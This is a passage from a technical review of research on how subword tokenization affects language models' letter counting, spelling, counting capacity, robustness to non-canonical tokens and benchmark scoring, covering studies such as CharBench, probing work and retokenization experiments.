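Uzan and Pinter criticise both kinds of experiment for altering the input. Separators lengthen the text and make it unlike anything in ordinary training data, so a change in accuracy may have several causes. CharBench instead compares unaltered words that tokenize differently. Its 175,000 strings come from a general collection of English text and are 4 to 10 characters long, with equal coverage of each length. Seven models answered four kinds of question, with instructions to give only the final number.

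The table shows the average accuracy of the seven models, the accuracy of GPT-4o (the best of them), and how strongly three properties correlated with GPT-4o's success. A negative correlation means that accuracy fell as the property increased.

| Question | Average accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | Number of tokens | Word length | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% | 0.009 | −0.099 | n/a |
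| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.108 | −0.301 | n/a |
| Where does a letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% | 0.059 | −0.136 | −0.245 |
| Where does a letter last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% | 0.020 | −0.180 | −0.259 |

The number of tokens had almost nothing to do with whether GPT-4o counted a letter correctly. The number of occurrences mattered much more, and accuracy was lower when the letter occurred more often (correlation −0.340). This agrees with earlier work by Fu and colleagues. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that they traced letter-counting errors to the difficulty of keeping track of repetitions rather than to token frequency.

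When GPT-4o had to locate letters, however, its accuracy correlated more strongly with the length of the token containing the letter than with any other property Uzan and Pinter measured. This would make sense if a model encodes roughly which letters a long token contains but encodes their order less reliably. But the correlation was only −0.259, so token length accounts for about 7% of the variation in whether an answer was right.

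Some correct answers may also come from guessing. On the question about a letter's last occurrence, three of the weaker models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5) did much better when the answer lay near the end of the word, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.47. Models tended to answer this question with positions that were too late, and a bias toward late positions would produce the same pattern even if they could not locate the letter.

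### Why the experiments disagree

The way the models answered probably explains much of the conflict. A model that answers immediately has to find the letters and count them in one pass, and separating the letters only makes finding them easier. If the model fails at counting, separating the letters can't help much. That would explain why tokenization had a weak effect in CharBench, where models could give only a number, and why separating the letters in long strings made a large difference for GPT-4o mini only when it wrote down a running count. Xu and Ma's models could write more than a number, but the basic question didn't ask them to.

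Answering immediately cannot be the whole explanation, because separating the letters improved GPT-4o mini's immediate answers on short strings. The choice of text probably matters too. Xu and Ma used English words, whose tokens appear in many contexts that reveal their spelling. A chunk like "abaa" from a random string has little use outside such a test, so a model has had less opportunity to learn its letters and benefits more from seeing them separately. The random strings were also longer than most words and contained far more of the letter in question.

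Separators also make letters easier to count, so some of the gain Zhang and colleagues found may come from the layout and not from the tokens. Forced single-character tokens avoid this problem, but they are unfamiliar to the model. If that hurts performance as much as the visible letters help, the two effects could cancel out and produce Xu and Ma's result.

Even when each letter is its own token, a model may count some letters more accurately than others. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on strings of 80 to 100 letters that mixed z, b, r and e, with each letter in quotation marks. The model counted the rare letter z correctly 61.6% of the time and the common letter e 51.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that the token for a common letter carries more associations, which interfere with counting.

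A cleaner experiment would use the same words throughout, vary only how they are split into tokens, and compare immediate answers with step-by-step ones. It would also separately ask the model to spell each word. If a model spells "strawberry" correctly but still reports two r's, it has passed the check on reading the letters, and its mistake was in how it used them.

### Letter counts that models encode but don't report

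Another way to find out whether a model represents the letters in its tokens is to look inside it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt ended just before the answer, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the most likely next token counted as the model's answer. The correct count was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and most of the versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%.

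The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Answering "1" by default may also inflate scores on other tests. CharBench balances its words by length, and a given letter usually occurs only once in a short word, so a model that always answers "1" would do well there. This may partly explain why Mistral-7B scored 71.7% on CharBench's letter counting, where its accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose.

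Datta and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's internal activity. At each layer and position, this activity is a list of numbers h, the hidden state. A probe computes

z = Wh,

where W is a table of weights learned from examples. The largest entry of z is the predicted count. The researchers trained separate probes for each letter and tested them on words that had not appeared in the probes' training data.

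In the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens predicted how many times a letter occurred in the token with more than 90% accuracy. Probes on the last token of a word predicted the count for the whole word with more than 80% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Probes could recover the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

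To see where the answer went wrong, the researchers converted the hidden states at successive layers into probabilities for the next token. They tracked the gap

Δₚ = P(answer the model gave) − P(correct answer).

This gap widened in the last layers of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen and about 7% in Llama. Datta and colleagues describe this as suppression, in which the network contains the correct count but its last layers override it with a simpler strategy. They found the same pattern in the larger models they tested.

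This is the best direct evidence for the later-fault view, but the probes show only that information about the count is present in a form that a simple calculation can extract. The model may not extract it. Each probe also has an easier task than the model, because it learns from many labelled examples to count one particular letter. The model has to read from the prompt which letter to count and then select the right information.

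A probe may also rely on features that correlate with the letter count. Long words tend to contain more of any letter, and words ending in "-ness" have at least two s's. Some researchers check for memorisation by training a probe on random labels. Datta and colleagues argue that they don't need this check because no word occurs in both their training and test data. This split prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising words, but the probe could still use clues that different words share.

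The measure of suppression is also limited because the researchers calculated it on about 100 prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. The wrong answer must end up ahead of the correct one by the final layer in all of these, so the gap is likely to widen somewhat whatever the mechanism. Stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers copy activity from one run of the model into another and observe the effect on the answer. When they copied the activity of one final-layer component from a run of Qwen2.5-3B on the original prompt, the correct answer became less likely, as expected if the model were suppressing it. The researchers found no component that specialised in carrying information about letters to the end of the prompt.

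Hou and colleagues used probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how often each character occurred in a string. The probes far outperformed ones trained on shuffled labels. Most of the information about characters appeared within the first two or three layers. It was most complete for normal words and special symbols, less complete for words with typos, and least complete for random letters. The model's access to letters therefore depends on how familiar the text is, as the robustness view suggests. Scrambling a word may make its letters harder for the model to recover, even though none are removed.

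### Counting without spelling

A test can also remove spelling from the task and leave only the counting. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models a series of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The models didn't have to find letters inside a longer word or tell one kind of item from another. Dai and Fan tested 205 models, some both with and without reasoning, for 296 measurements in total.

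A model's counting capacity is the length of series up to which it usually gives the exact answer. It was estimated by fitting a cutoff τ to each model's right and wrong answers, with accuracy above one half for series up to length τ and below one half for longer ones. In every measurement with a clear boundary, the model eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Between the earliest and latest groups of models, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold, while the median length of text the models accept grew about 80-fold.

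These limits help explain the poor results on long strings, but "strawberry" has only three r's, well within the range of a model that can count to 50. Letter counting also requires the model to pick out one letter among others, and having to select what to count makes the task much harder, even when every item is plainly visible. When Dai and Fan mixed the target with other items, the accuracy of six open models fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts that the same models handled easily when all the items were alike.

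The format of the items also mattered. One model could count up to 89 a's separated by commas, but only up to 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models explained 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and format explained 6%. The rest came from interactions between model and format and from random variation. The models' share was high partly because the 16 models differed widely in ability. Among the six open models, whose capacities were closer together, model differences explained 39% and format explained 30%.

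Fragmentation alone does not explain these shifts. In an earlier version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, changing the character or the separator sometimes altered a model's capacity even though the number of tokens hardly changed. The effect seems to depend on which tokens the model receives as well as how many.

A model might also count correctly but write the number wrong. Errors of exactly one hundred were common beyond the boundary, and a dropped or changed digit could produce them. To test this, Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words, as four separate digits, or as the last digit alone. In the seven model configurations that followed these instructions, capacity did not shift in a consistent direction. When the answer was in words, capacity was between 0.80 and 1.28 times its usual value, with a median of 1.00.

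Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only one of the seven models to make the errors of one hundred. Past its boundary, its answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors with ordinary numerals, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with separate digits. The model must therefore have lost the hundred before it wrote its final answer. It reasons before it answers, so it could have lost the hundred during the written reasoning.

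A count that can be read from a model's hidden states may play no part in its answer. In the six open models, Dai and Fan could read the count from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, in every layer they examined. But when they changed the readable value there, the model's answer stayed the same almost everywhere. Changing it across all the items in the middle layers changed the answer in only three of the six models. A probe alone could not have distinguished where the model used the count from where the count was merely present.

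### What reasoning adds and what it costs

Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o scored close to 100% on all their tasks when it reasoned before answering, which lets a model spell the word out first. The question and its tokens were the same with or without reasoning, so the model's failures when it answered directly don't show that it lacked the spellings.

Additional training was a less dependable remedy. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on letter counting, and its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at finding the length of a word fell from 74.6% to 64.4%, and at counting distinct letters from 57.8% to 35.0%, so the model had not learned a general ability to read letters.

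SubTokenTest compares models with and without reasoning on practical tasks that depend on individual characters. These include reading maps from the puzzle game Sokoban, hiding parts of private numbers, and finding the differences between two grids of symbols. Scores for four of the tasks are below, with the average number of tokens each model wrote in brackets. Scores are percentages except for the grids, where they run from 0 to 1 and fall for both missed and falsely reported differences.

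| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban map | 79% (331) | 99% (1,478) | 48% (44) | 98% (891) |
| Hiding private numbers | 54% (241) | 96% (3,216) | 59% (239) | 98% (2,579) |
| Differences between grids | 0.07 (1,331) | 0.97 (12,665) | 0.04 (79) | 0.98 (6,624) |
| Aligning a table | 41% (425) | 24% (15,281) | 21% (418) | 36% (9,981) |

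The reasoning models did far better on the first three tasks but used 4 to 84 times as many tokens. Hou and colleagues found that these models often succeeded by breaking tokens into characters and working through them one by one. DeepSeek-R1, however, aligned fewer tables correctly than DeepSeek-V3, even though it wrote 36 times as much.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much more than reasoning, so a comparison within one model is more informative. On a task that involved finding diagonal lines of five stones on a game board, o4-mini scored 42% at its low reasoning setting and 97% at its high one. It averaged 2,069 tokens per problem on the board tasks at the low setting and 13,037 at the high one.

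Reasoning did not reliably help smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 11% on the Sokoban maps, compared with 29% for an ordinary model of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model scored 69%, compared with 37% for the ordinary model. When Hou and colleagues controlled how long the smaller reasoning model worked on biological sequences, its performance peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

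Reasoning helped much less with counting identical items. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on, but the median change in capacity was zero. Individual models gained or lost considerably. Dai and Fan suggest that written reasoning helps when a model can connect each note to a particular place in the input. In "strawberry", it can write each letter beside a running total and see which letter comes next. In a long row of identical a's, nothing shows which a it has just counted.

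The length of answer an evaluator allows affects what a letter task measures. A model that fails when it can write only a number may pass when it can spell the word first. Both results are valid, but only the second is a reasonable guide to whether the model can recover the letters.

### The strawberry question as training data

Rabe and colleagues report that, about two years after the original question became well known, the most advanced models answered it correctly when asked directly but still made mistakes on small variations. In November 2025, the researchers found errors by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. One occurred when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a distracting parenthesis, and another when they asked about a made-up word.

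They also published exchanges from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. A model that has memorised the answer "three" can give it without using the word's spelling, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model can read the letters inside its tokens.

These are selected examples of failure, which Rabe and colleagues say took only a few attempts to find. They show that the errors existed but not how common they were, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved. The examples are mainly useful for designing tests. A spelling test should use many words with different correct answers and include misspelled and invented words, which are less likely to have appeared in similar questions in a model's training data.

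### Giving the model its letters

Instead of changing the test, developers can change what the model receives. Rabe and colleagues kept the usual tokens but built spelling into their embeddings. For a token t, the model receives the average of two parts:

e(t) = ½ [e_tok(t) + e_chars(t)].

The first part, e_tok, is the ordinary embedding. The second, e_chars, combines the embeddings of the token's first 16 bytes and marks each byte's position. The model therefore no longer has to learn from its training text that "berry" contains two r's.

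They trained two models of about 900 million parameters on the same data in the same order, one with these embeddings and one without. With three worked examples in each prompt, the results were as follows:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Embeddings with spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0.0% | 0.0% |

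Because the two models differ only in their embeddings, this is good evidence that missing spelling information causes some letter-counting errors. Even with this information, the improved model still miscounted in nearly three quarters of cases. Neither model reversed any of the 100 test words, and both usually wrote the word forwards. These models are tiny by current standards, so larger ones might make better use of the letters, or might benefit less from the added information because they learn more spellings from text.

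The new embeddings also lowered the model's average error in predicting ordinary text, from 2.912 to 2.897. This gain is harder to attribute to spelling, because the error still fell to 2.901 when the researchers gave each token the spelling of a different, randomly chosen token.

Models that read bytes do not use subword tokens. According to Rabe and colleagues, character-level models can match or outperform token-based models trained on the same data, but they need far more computation because the same text becomes a much longer sequence. The Byte Latent Transformer, by Pagnoni and colleagues, addresses this by grouping bytes into patches whose size varies with the text. Such models receive the letters directly, but Hou and colleagues note that they still struggle with character-level tasks.

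The experiments with ordinary models make this unsurprising. GPT-4o mini miscounted the a's in 44% of strings with 30 to 40 letters, even when every letter had its own token and the prompt told it to count step by step. A model that reads bytes still has to keep count, pick out one letter among others and put letters in a new order. It also has to learn which bytes belong together, because some letters take more than one byte. For example, é is usually encoded as two.

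## Changing the tokens while the text stays the same

Putting commas or spaces between letters changes the text as well as the tokens, which is one reason the letter-counting experiments are hard to interpret. Retokenization avoids this problem by splitting the same text into different tokens. The meaning, correct answer and rarity of the text stay fixed, so any systematic change in accuracy must come from the tokens.

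### Tokenization invariance

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi define the ideal result formally. Let T(x) be the set of all tokenizations of a text x. A model f satisfies tokenization invariance if

f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for all t₁ and t₂ in T(x).

Here f(t) can be the model's probabilities, its internal representations or its answers. Researchers usually measure how much accuracy falls when they replace the canonical tokenization with another one.

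Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate the idea with the word "revolution" and a small vocabulary that contains all single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The word then has nine tokenizations: the whole word, and eight others that come from keeping or splitting each of the three shorter pieces. Four of the nine are:

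| Tokenization | Number of tokens |
|---|---|
| revolution (canonical) | 1 |
| re, v, ol, ution | 4 |
| re, v, o, l, ution | 5 |
| r, e, v, o, l, u, t, i, o, n | 10 |

A model with perfect tokenization invariance would answer a question about revolutions in the same way for all nine.

If a model still solves a problem when the words are split into smaller tokens, the splitting alone doesn't stop the model from reading that problem. A failure is harder to interpret because it could come from misreading or from unfamiliarity alone.

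### English text in unfamiliar tokens

Zheng and colleagues ran the test on 20 English benchmarks, including school science, general knowledge, mathematics and reading comprehension. They used two kinds of non-canonical tokenization. One split the canonical tokens at random, with every finer tokenization equally likely, and the other gave each character its own token. They measured retention, accuracy with the new tokens as a share of accuracy with the canonical ones.

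The table shows average retention for three instruction-tuned models. The last two columns give accuracy on two of the benchmarks, first with canonical tokens and then with single characters.

| Model | Retention, random tokens | Retention, single characters | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% → 78.8% | 94.4% → 90.8% |
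| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% → 66.0% | 91.3% → 69.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% → 38.1% | 85.4% → 36.4% |

Qwen's results are strong evidence against a simple version of the access view. It solved more than three quarters of the mathematics problems with every word split into letters, so broken tokens alone can't explain a complete collapse in accuracy on problems like these. OLMo's results are much weaker than its retention suggests, because retention includes correct guesses. The science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, not far below OLMo's 36.4%.

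Zheng and colleagues varied how many merges the tokenizer skipped and found that average retention fell as the token sequence grew longer relative to the canonical one (p = 0.003).

Models also retained slightly more of their accuracy when they wrote a short answer than when they picked an option. The researchers suggest that the models benefit from reading their own output, which they write in ordinary tokens even when the question has been split into pieces.

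### When another tokenization works better

The canonical tokenization is not always the best for a task. Zheng and colleagues built four tests in which they expected a different tokenization to help Llama-3.1-8B, and it helped in all four.

| Task | Change to the tokens | Canonical | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the most common letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose first letters spell a given acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
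| Choose the correct description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract 10-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The arithmetic result is the most informative. Llama's tokenizer splits 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3, while the researchers split it into 8, 492, 079 and 913. Both versions have four tokens, so sequence length and fragmentation cannot explain the difference in scores. The researchers' version splits the number where people put commas, so each token stands for units, thousands, millions or billions. An evaluator who saw only the 36.5% score would have badly underestimated how well the model can add and subtract.

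The gain in letter counting contrasts with Xu and Ma's finding that single-character tokens brought no noticeable improvement, but it is modest and does not extend to every task about letters. On CUTE, the benchmark of spelling and text manipulation, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 52.7% with single-character tokens. The gain on code is harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model gets more direct access to the spelling of the code, but they did not test this.

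### Why base models write nonsense

The models in these tests had all gone through instruction tuning, in which developers take a base model, trained to continue text, and train it further on pairs of instructions and responses. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models an instruction tokenized as single characters, the models wrote text full of errors such as "haviin" and "hoome". At most 32% of their words appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words. The first stage of instruction tuning brought most of the improvement.

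To find out which part of the tuning mattered, the researchers tuned a small Llama model in several ways. With ordinary tuning, 79% of its words were on the list. When they removed the formatting that separates the instruction from the response, the figure fell to 7%. Replacing that formatting with simple "Question" and "Answer" labels worked. Keeping the formatting but filling it with pieces of continuous text did not, giving only 18%. The model seems to need to learn that its response is a separate turn, not a continuation of the text before it.

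Zheng and colleagues propose that models understand the unusual tokens but treat them as misspellings. A base model continues a badly spelled text with more bad spelling, whereas a tuned model answers in clean prose whatever the instruction looks like. They tested this on the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word given in single characters | 90.8% | 92.0% |
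| Tell a misspelled word from a correct word in single characters | 48.2% | 55.8% |

The base model passed the first test, a reading check, almost as often as the tuned model. The base model's nonsensical output therefore doesn't show that it failed to read the words, which in this case supports the view that the fault occurs after reading. But the check used single common words, with instructions to correct any typos, so it doesn't show that the model could recover every word of a long problem.

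The second test is weaker evidence. Guessing would score 50%, so the results could come from a model that treats both words as misspelled or from one that can't judge the spelling of either.

### How models rebuild words from characters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined the hidden states of three tuned models given questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared each character's hidden state with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary and listed the five best matches. The recovery score is the share of the question's original tokens that appear in any of these lists. The table gives the range of scores over four question-answering benchmarks, using the best layer for each.

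| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

The models seem to turn characters back into words. But the share of tokens a model recovers does not predict how well it keeps its accuracy, since Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen and lost far more accuracy.

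Timing may explain part of this. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. When Yang and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that matched the original words, accuracy fell sharply in all three models if the removal started in the early layers, but hardly changed if it started later. The models apparently use the words early, so a word that becomes readable only in a late layer may come too late to help.

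The researchers also stopped characters of the same original token from exchanging information in the early layers. This reduced recovery and accuracy, which is further evidence that the models depend on rebuilding the words.

### Why results in English don't carry over

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the comparison in 27 languages, including English, with six tasks. They split up the whole prompt, including the answer options, and left only the system prompt and special tokens intact. The average losses, relative to accuracy with canonical tokens, were as follows:

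| Model | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The English study also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 12.3% with random tokens and 20.6% with single characters. Its losses across the 27 languages were about twice as large, although the two studies used different tasks and slightly different ways of choosing random tokens.

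English has several advantages. Much of the text that developers use to build tokenizers is in English, and English words change form relatively little and are separated by spaces. The training data probably also contains more variants of each English word, with typos, capitals and different endings, which gives a model more chances to learn how the pieces relate. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of vocabulary, training data and other factors. Separating them would require models that differ in only one of these respects, such as models trained on the same data with different tokenizers.

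They do find a link with fragmentation. Using questions from a multilingual version of the science benchmark, they predicted whether a model would answer correctly with non-canonical tokens, based on whether it answered correctly with canonical tokens and how many canonical tokens the question had per word. In English, the coefficient for tokens per word was −1.11 (p = 0.021), so each additional token per word lowered the predicted odds of a correct answer by about two thirds. The coefficient was similar in Chinese (−0.97) but much closer to zero in Italian (−0.15) and Basque (−0.14). Fragmentation is therefore a useful warning sign in only some languages.

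Qwen's tokenizer already splits Bengali almost into single characters, so splitting the text fully into single characters barely changes its tokens. Qwen's accuracy on the Bengali science questions fell only from 57.7% to 53.0% after this change, while Gemma's fell from 65.6% to 47.0%. A small drop can therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar tokens well, or only that the new tokens were nearly the same as the old ones.

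Longer sequences could by themselves cause some of the accuracy loss. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test with non-canonical tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and rose slightly in French, but it fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. The average loss over the 24 languages tested was about 2.8 percentage points. Moving token boundaries can therefore lower accuracy even when the length stays almost the same. The losses were smaller than with longer tokenizations, but this doesn't prove that length causes the difference, because a tokenization of nearly the same length usually leaves most tokens unchanged.

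In the same comparison, accuracy in Chinese fell only from 86.9% to 86.7%, so the divide is not simply between English and all other languages. Zheng and colleagues had also found that Qwen-2.5-7B lost just 2.0 and 3.6 points on two Chinese benchmarks when each Chinese character became a separate unit.

### What training on varied tokenizations repairs

If models fail because they were trained only on canonical sequences, training on other sequences should help. Steger and colleagues tested this with questions about the letters inside words. They trained a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on these questions with canonical tokens, and it lost 29.8% of its accuracy when they switched to random tokenizations. When they instead split tokens at random during training, accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions, and the model did no worse on questions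 with canonical tokens.

Varying the tokens only during pretraining made a much smaller model slightly more robust to token changes. Splitting the tokens in the prompt's worked examples also helped somewhat, without any training. With ten canonically tokenized examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 83.8% on canonical letter questions and 72.3% on heavily split ones. With split examples, it scored 86.4% and 80.7%. The gains on general knowledge and common-sense questions were smaller.

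Ghosh and Jyothi also describe training on varied tokenizations as an effective remedy, but their own figures support a weaker claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all 27 languages:

| Training data | Canonical accuracy | Single-character accuracy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 78.3% | 66.0% | 16.0% |
| 30 copies of each question, all canonical | 81.2% | 67.9% | 16.5% |
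| 30 copies of each question, varied tokens | 81.8% | 69.2% | 15.5% |

Accuracy rose with both kinds of token, but the gap between them barely narrowed. Most of the improvement also appeared when all the copies were canonical, so it came mainly from additional training on the questions. Steger and colleagues saw a much larger effect, possibly because they used about nine times as many questions and tested the model on the kind of task it was trained on. Neither result shows that brief training makes a model unaffected by tokenization in general.

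### Output that changes the tokens but not the word

A model can also output the same text with different tokens. *Say Anything but This*, by Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, studies this in open models with 270 million to 30 billion parameters. The researchers bracketed a random 5% of the words in news articles, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and told the models to replace only the bracketed words. In more than 11,000 trials, the model either replaced the word, repeated it with the same tokens, or repeated it with different tokens. The researchers call the last outcome a "phantom edit" and describe its share of the results as non-trivial. Larger models did not reliably avoid phantom edits.

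Of Gemma3-4B's phantom edits, 72.2% replaced a single token with another single token. Most of these swaps exchanged a token that includes a leading space for one that does not, as with the two tokens for "February". About 78% of all the phantom edits kept the same number of tokens, 19.7% used more and 2.3% used fewer. Some split a word in a new way, such as "HIV" into "H" and "IV".

Ayoobi and colleagues interpret these cases as models believing they made an edit because the token numbers changed. But they never measured such a belief, and there are simpler explanations.

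The brackets could cause many of the swaps. A word directly after a bracket has no space before it, so its token usually differs from the same word's token in running text. A model that ignores the instruction, copies the word and drops the bracket will produce a different token without attempting an edit. The comparison also ignores differences in spacing, so some phantom edits are ordinary tokenizations of slightly different text. In one type, a line break replaces the space before "However".

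Sampling could explain others. Ayoobi and colleagues had the models choose each token partly at random (at a temperature of 1.0), but excluded the least likely tokens. Models usually give non-canonical tokens little probability, according to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025), and in an example in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* the canonical sequence is the most likely one. Random choice alone is therefore probably not enough. But an instruction to replace a word makes its usual token less likely and other tokens more likely. A model might write "un" as the start of a different word and then complete it as "unbelievable".

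Many targets were also names, dates or acronyms, which have no obvious replacement, so a model that copies "February" in a news story may not be following the instruction, but this hardly counts as a reasoning failure.

Ayoobi and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from blocking the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. This cut the share of phantom edits to between 0% and 5%, and most models also repeated fewer words with the same tokens. They conclude that the models could have made the replacements all along. That may be true, but blocking the tokens that spell a word makes the word harder to repeat, whatever the reason for repeating it.

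A better control would ask the same models to copy the same bracketed articles without replacing anything. If the copies had just as many words in different tokens, the phantom edits would be a by-product of copying. Running the original task without random sampling would test the other explanation. Without these comparisons, the study shows that models sometimes spell a word with different tokens, but not that this misleads them.

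### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

A model can have trouble even with canonical tokens if the prompt ends partway through what would normally be a single token. In *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model given a prompt ending in "natural language processin" assigned "g" a probability of only 0.002. In its training text, "processing" with the space before it was always one token, so the split into "process" and "in" is evidence that the next letter isn't g.

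This is called the partial token problem, and it is why people are often advised not to end a prompt with a space. The first token of most English words includes the preceding space. If the prompt already ends with that space, the model has to continue with a less usual token that doesn't include it.

Xu and colleagues studied prompts that end with a complete word but in the middle of a token. This is rare in English but common in Chinese, where between 14% and 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. It also happens in German compounds and in code, where several punctuation marks often form one token. The researchers asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the first part of the repetition. In one Chinese example, "is a" is a single token, but the prompt stopped after "it is", and the model left out the "a".

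The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model write it again, requiring the new text to match what was removed. ByteSampler considers all token sequences that could cover the prompt.

| Text | Prompt ends between tokens | Prompt ends inside a token | With token healing | With ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
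| German | 89.5% | 16.4% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Code | 88.5% | 5.1% | 94.1% | 100% |

The model could repeat the sentences perfectly under ByteSampler, so its failures came from the position of the cut, not from an inability to copy. Larger models did no better and sometimes worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned their tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly.

This is consistent with the finding that models can read non-canonical tokens, since here the model has to write them, which is a different task. The problem rarely affects chatbots, because special markers separate the user's message from the reply. It matters most for code completion and for tests that score how a model continues an unfinished text.

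### The space before an answer letter

Multiple-choice tests often end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. But "Answer: D" has a space before the letter, and the evaluator has to decide whether to put it in the prompt or in the answer. The full text is the same either way, but the answer token changes. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space before it is token 423.

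*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two choices for 15 models on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects. All 15 scored higher when the space was part of the answer token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The gains on MMLU were at most about 2.5 percentage points, but they were enough to change which model came first:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the answer token |
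|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

The largest difference on any benchmark was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation. The models' confidence also usually matched their accuracy better; for Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

Labeling the options with numbers instead of letters provides a matched control, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer then always keeps the space separate and both methods use the same tokens. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2% with both methods when the options had numbers, but 61.5% with one method and 63.9% with the other when they had letters. Including five worked examples in the prompt did not remove the difference. When the model reasoned in writing first, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer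 significant.

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used library for running benchmarks, moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. Its developers explain why in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The usual way of calculating an answer's probability assumes that tokenizing the prompt and the answer separately gives the same tokens as tokenizing them together, which most widely used tokenizers do not guarantee. Moving the space avoids most of the cases where the tokens would differ. Other evaluation software follows different conventions, and *Mind the Gap* finds that one library, Lighteval, is inconsistent across its own datasets.

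An evaluator who compares an original problem with a rewritten one should therefore end both prompts the same way. Otherwise, a stray space at the end of the rewritten prompt could lower the model's score even if the model has no difficulty with the rewrite itself.

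## Numbers written with commas, in words and in other scripts

Writing numbers with commas, as in 1,200 instead of 1200, made two of OpenAI's models much more accurate on longer sums, even though it splits each number into more tokens. The improvement comes from digit grouping, the way a tokenizer cuts a long number into chunks, counting from the left or from the right.

### One sum, cut in two ways

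Commas override the usual grouping from the left in GPT-4's tokenizer, because no token in its vocabulary contains both a digit and a comma, so every comma ends a chunk. The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 then has these digit chunks:

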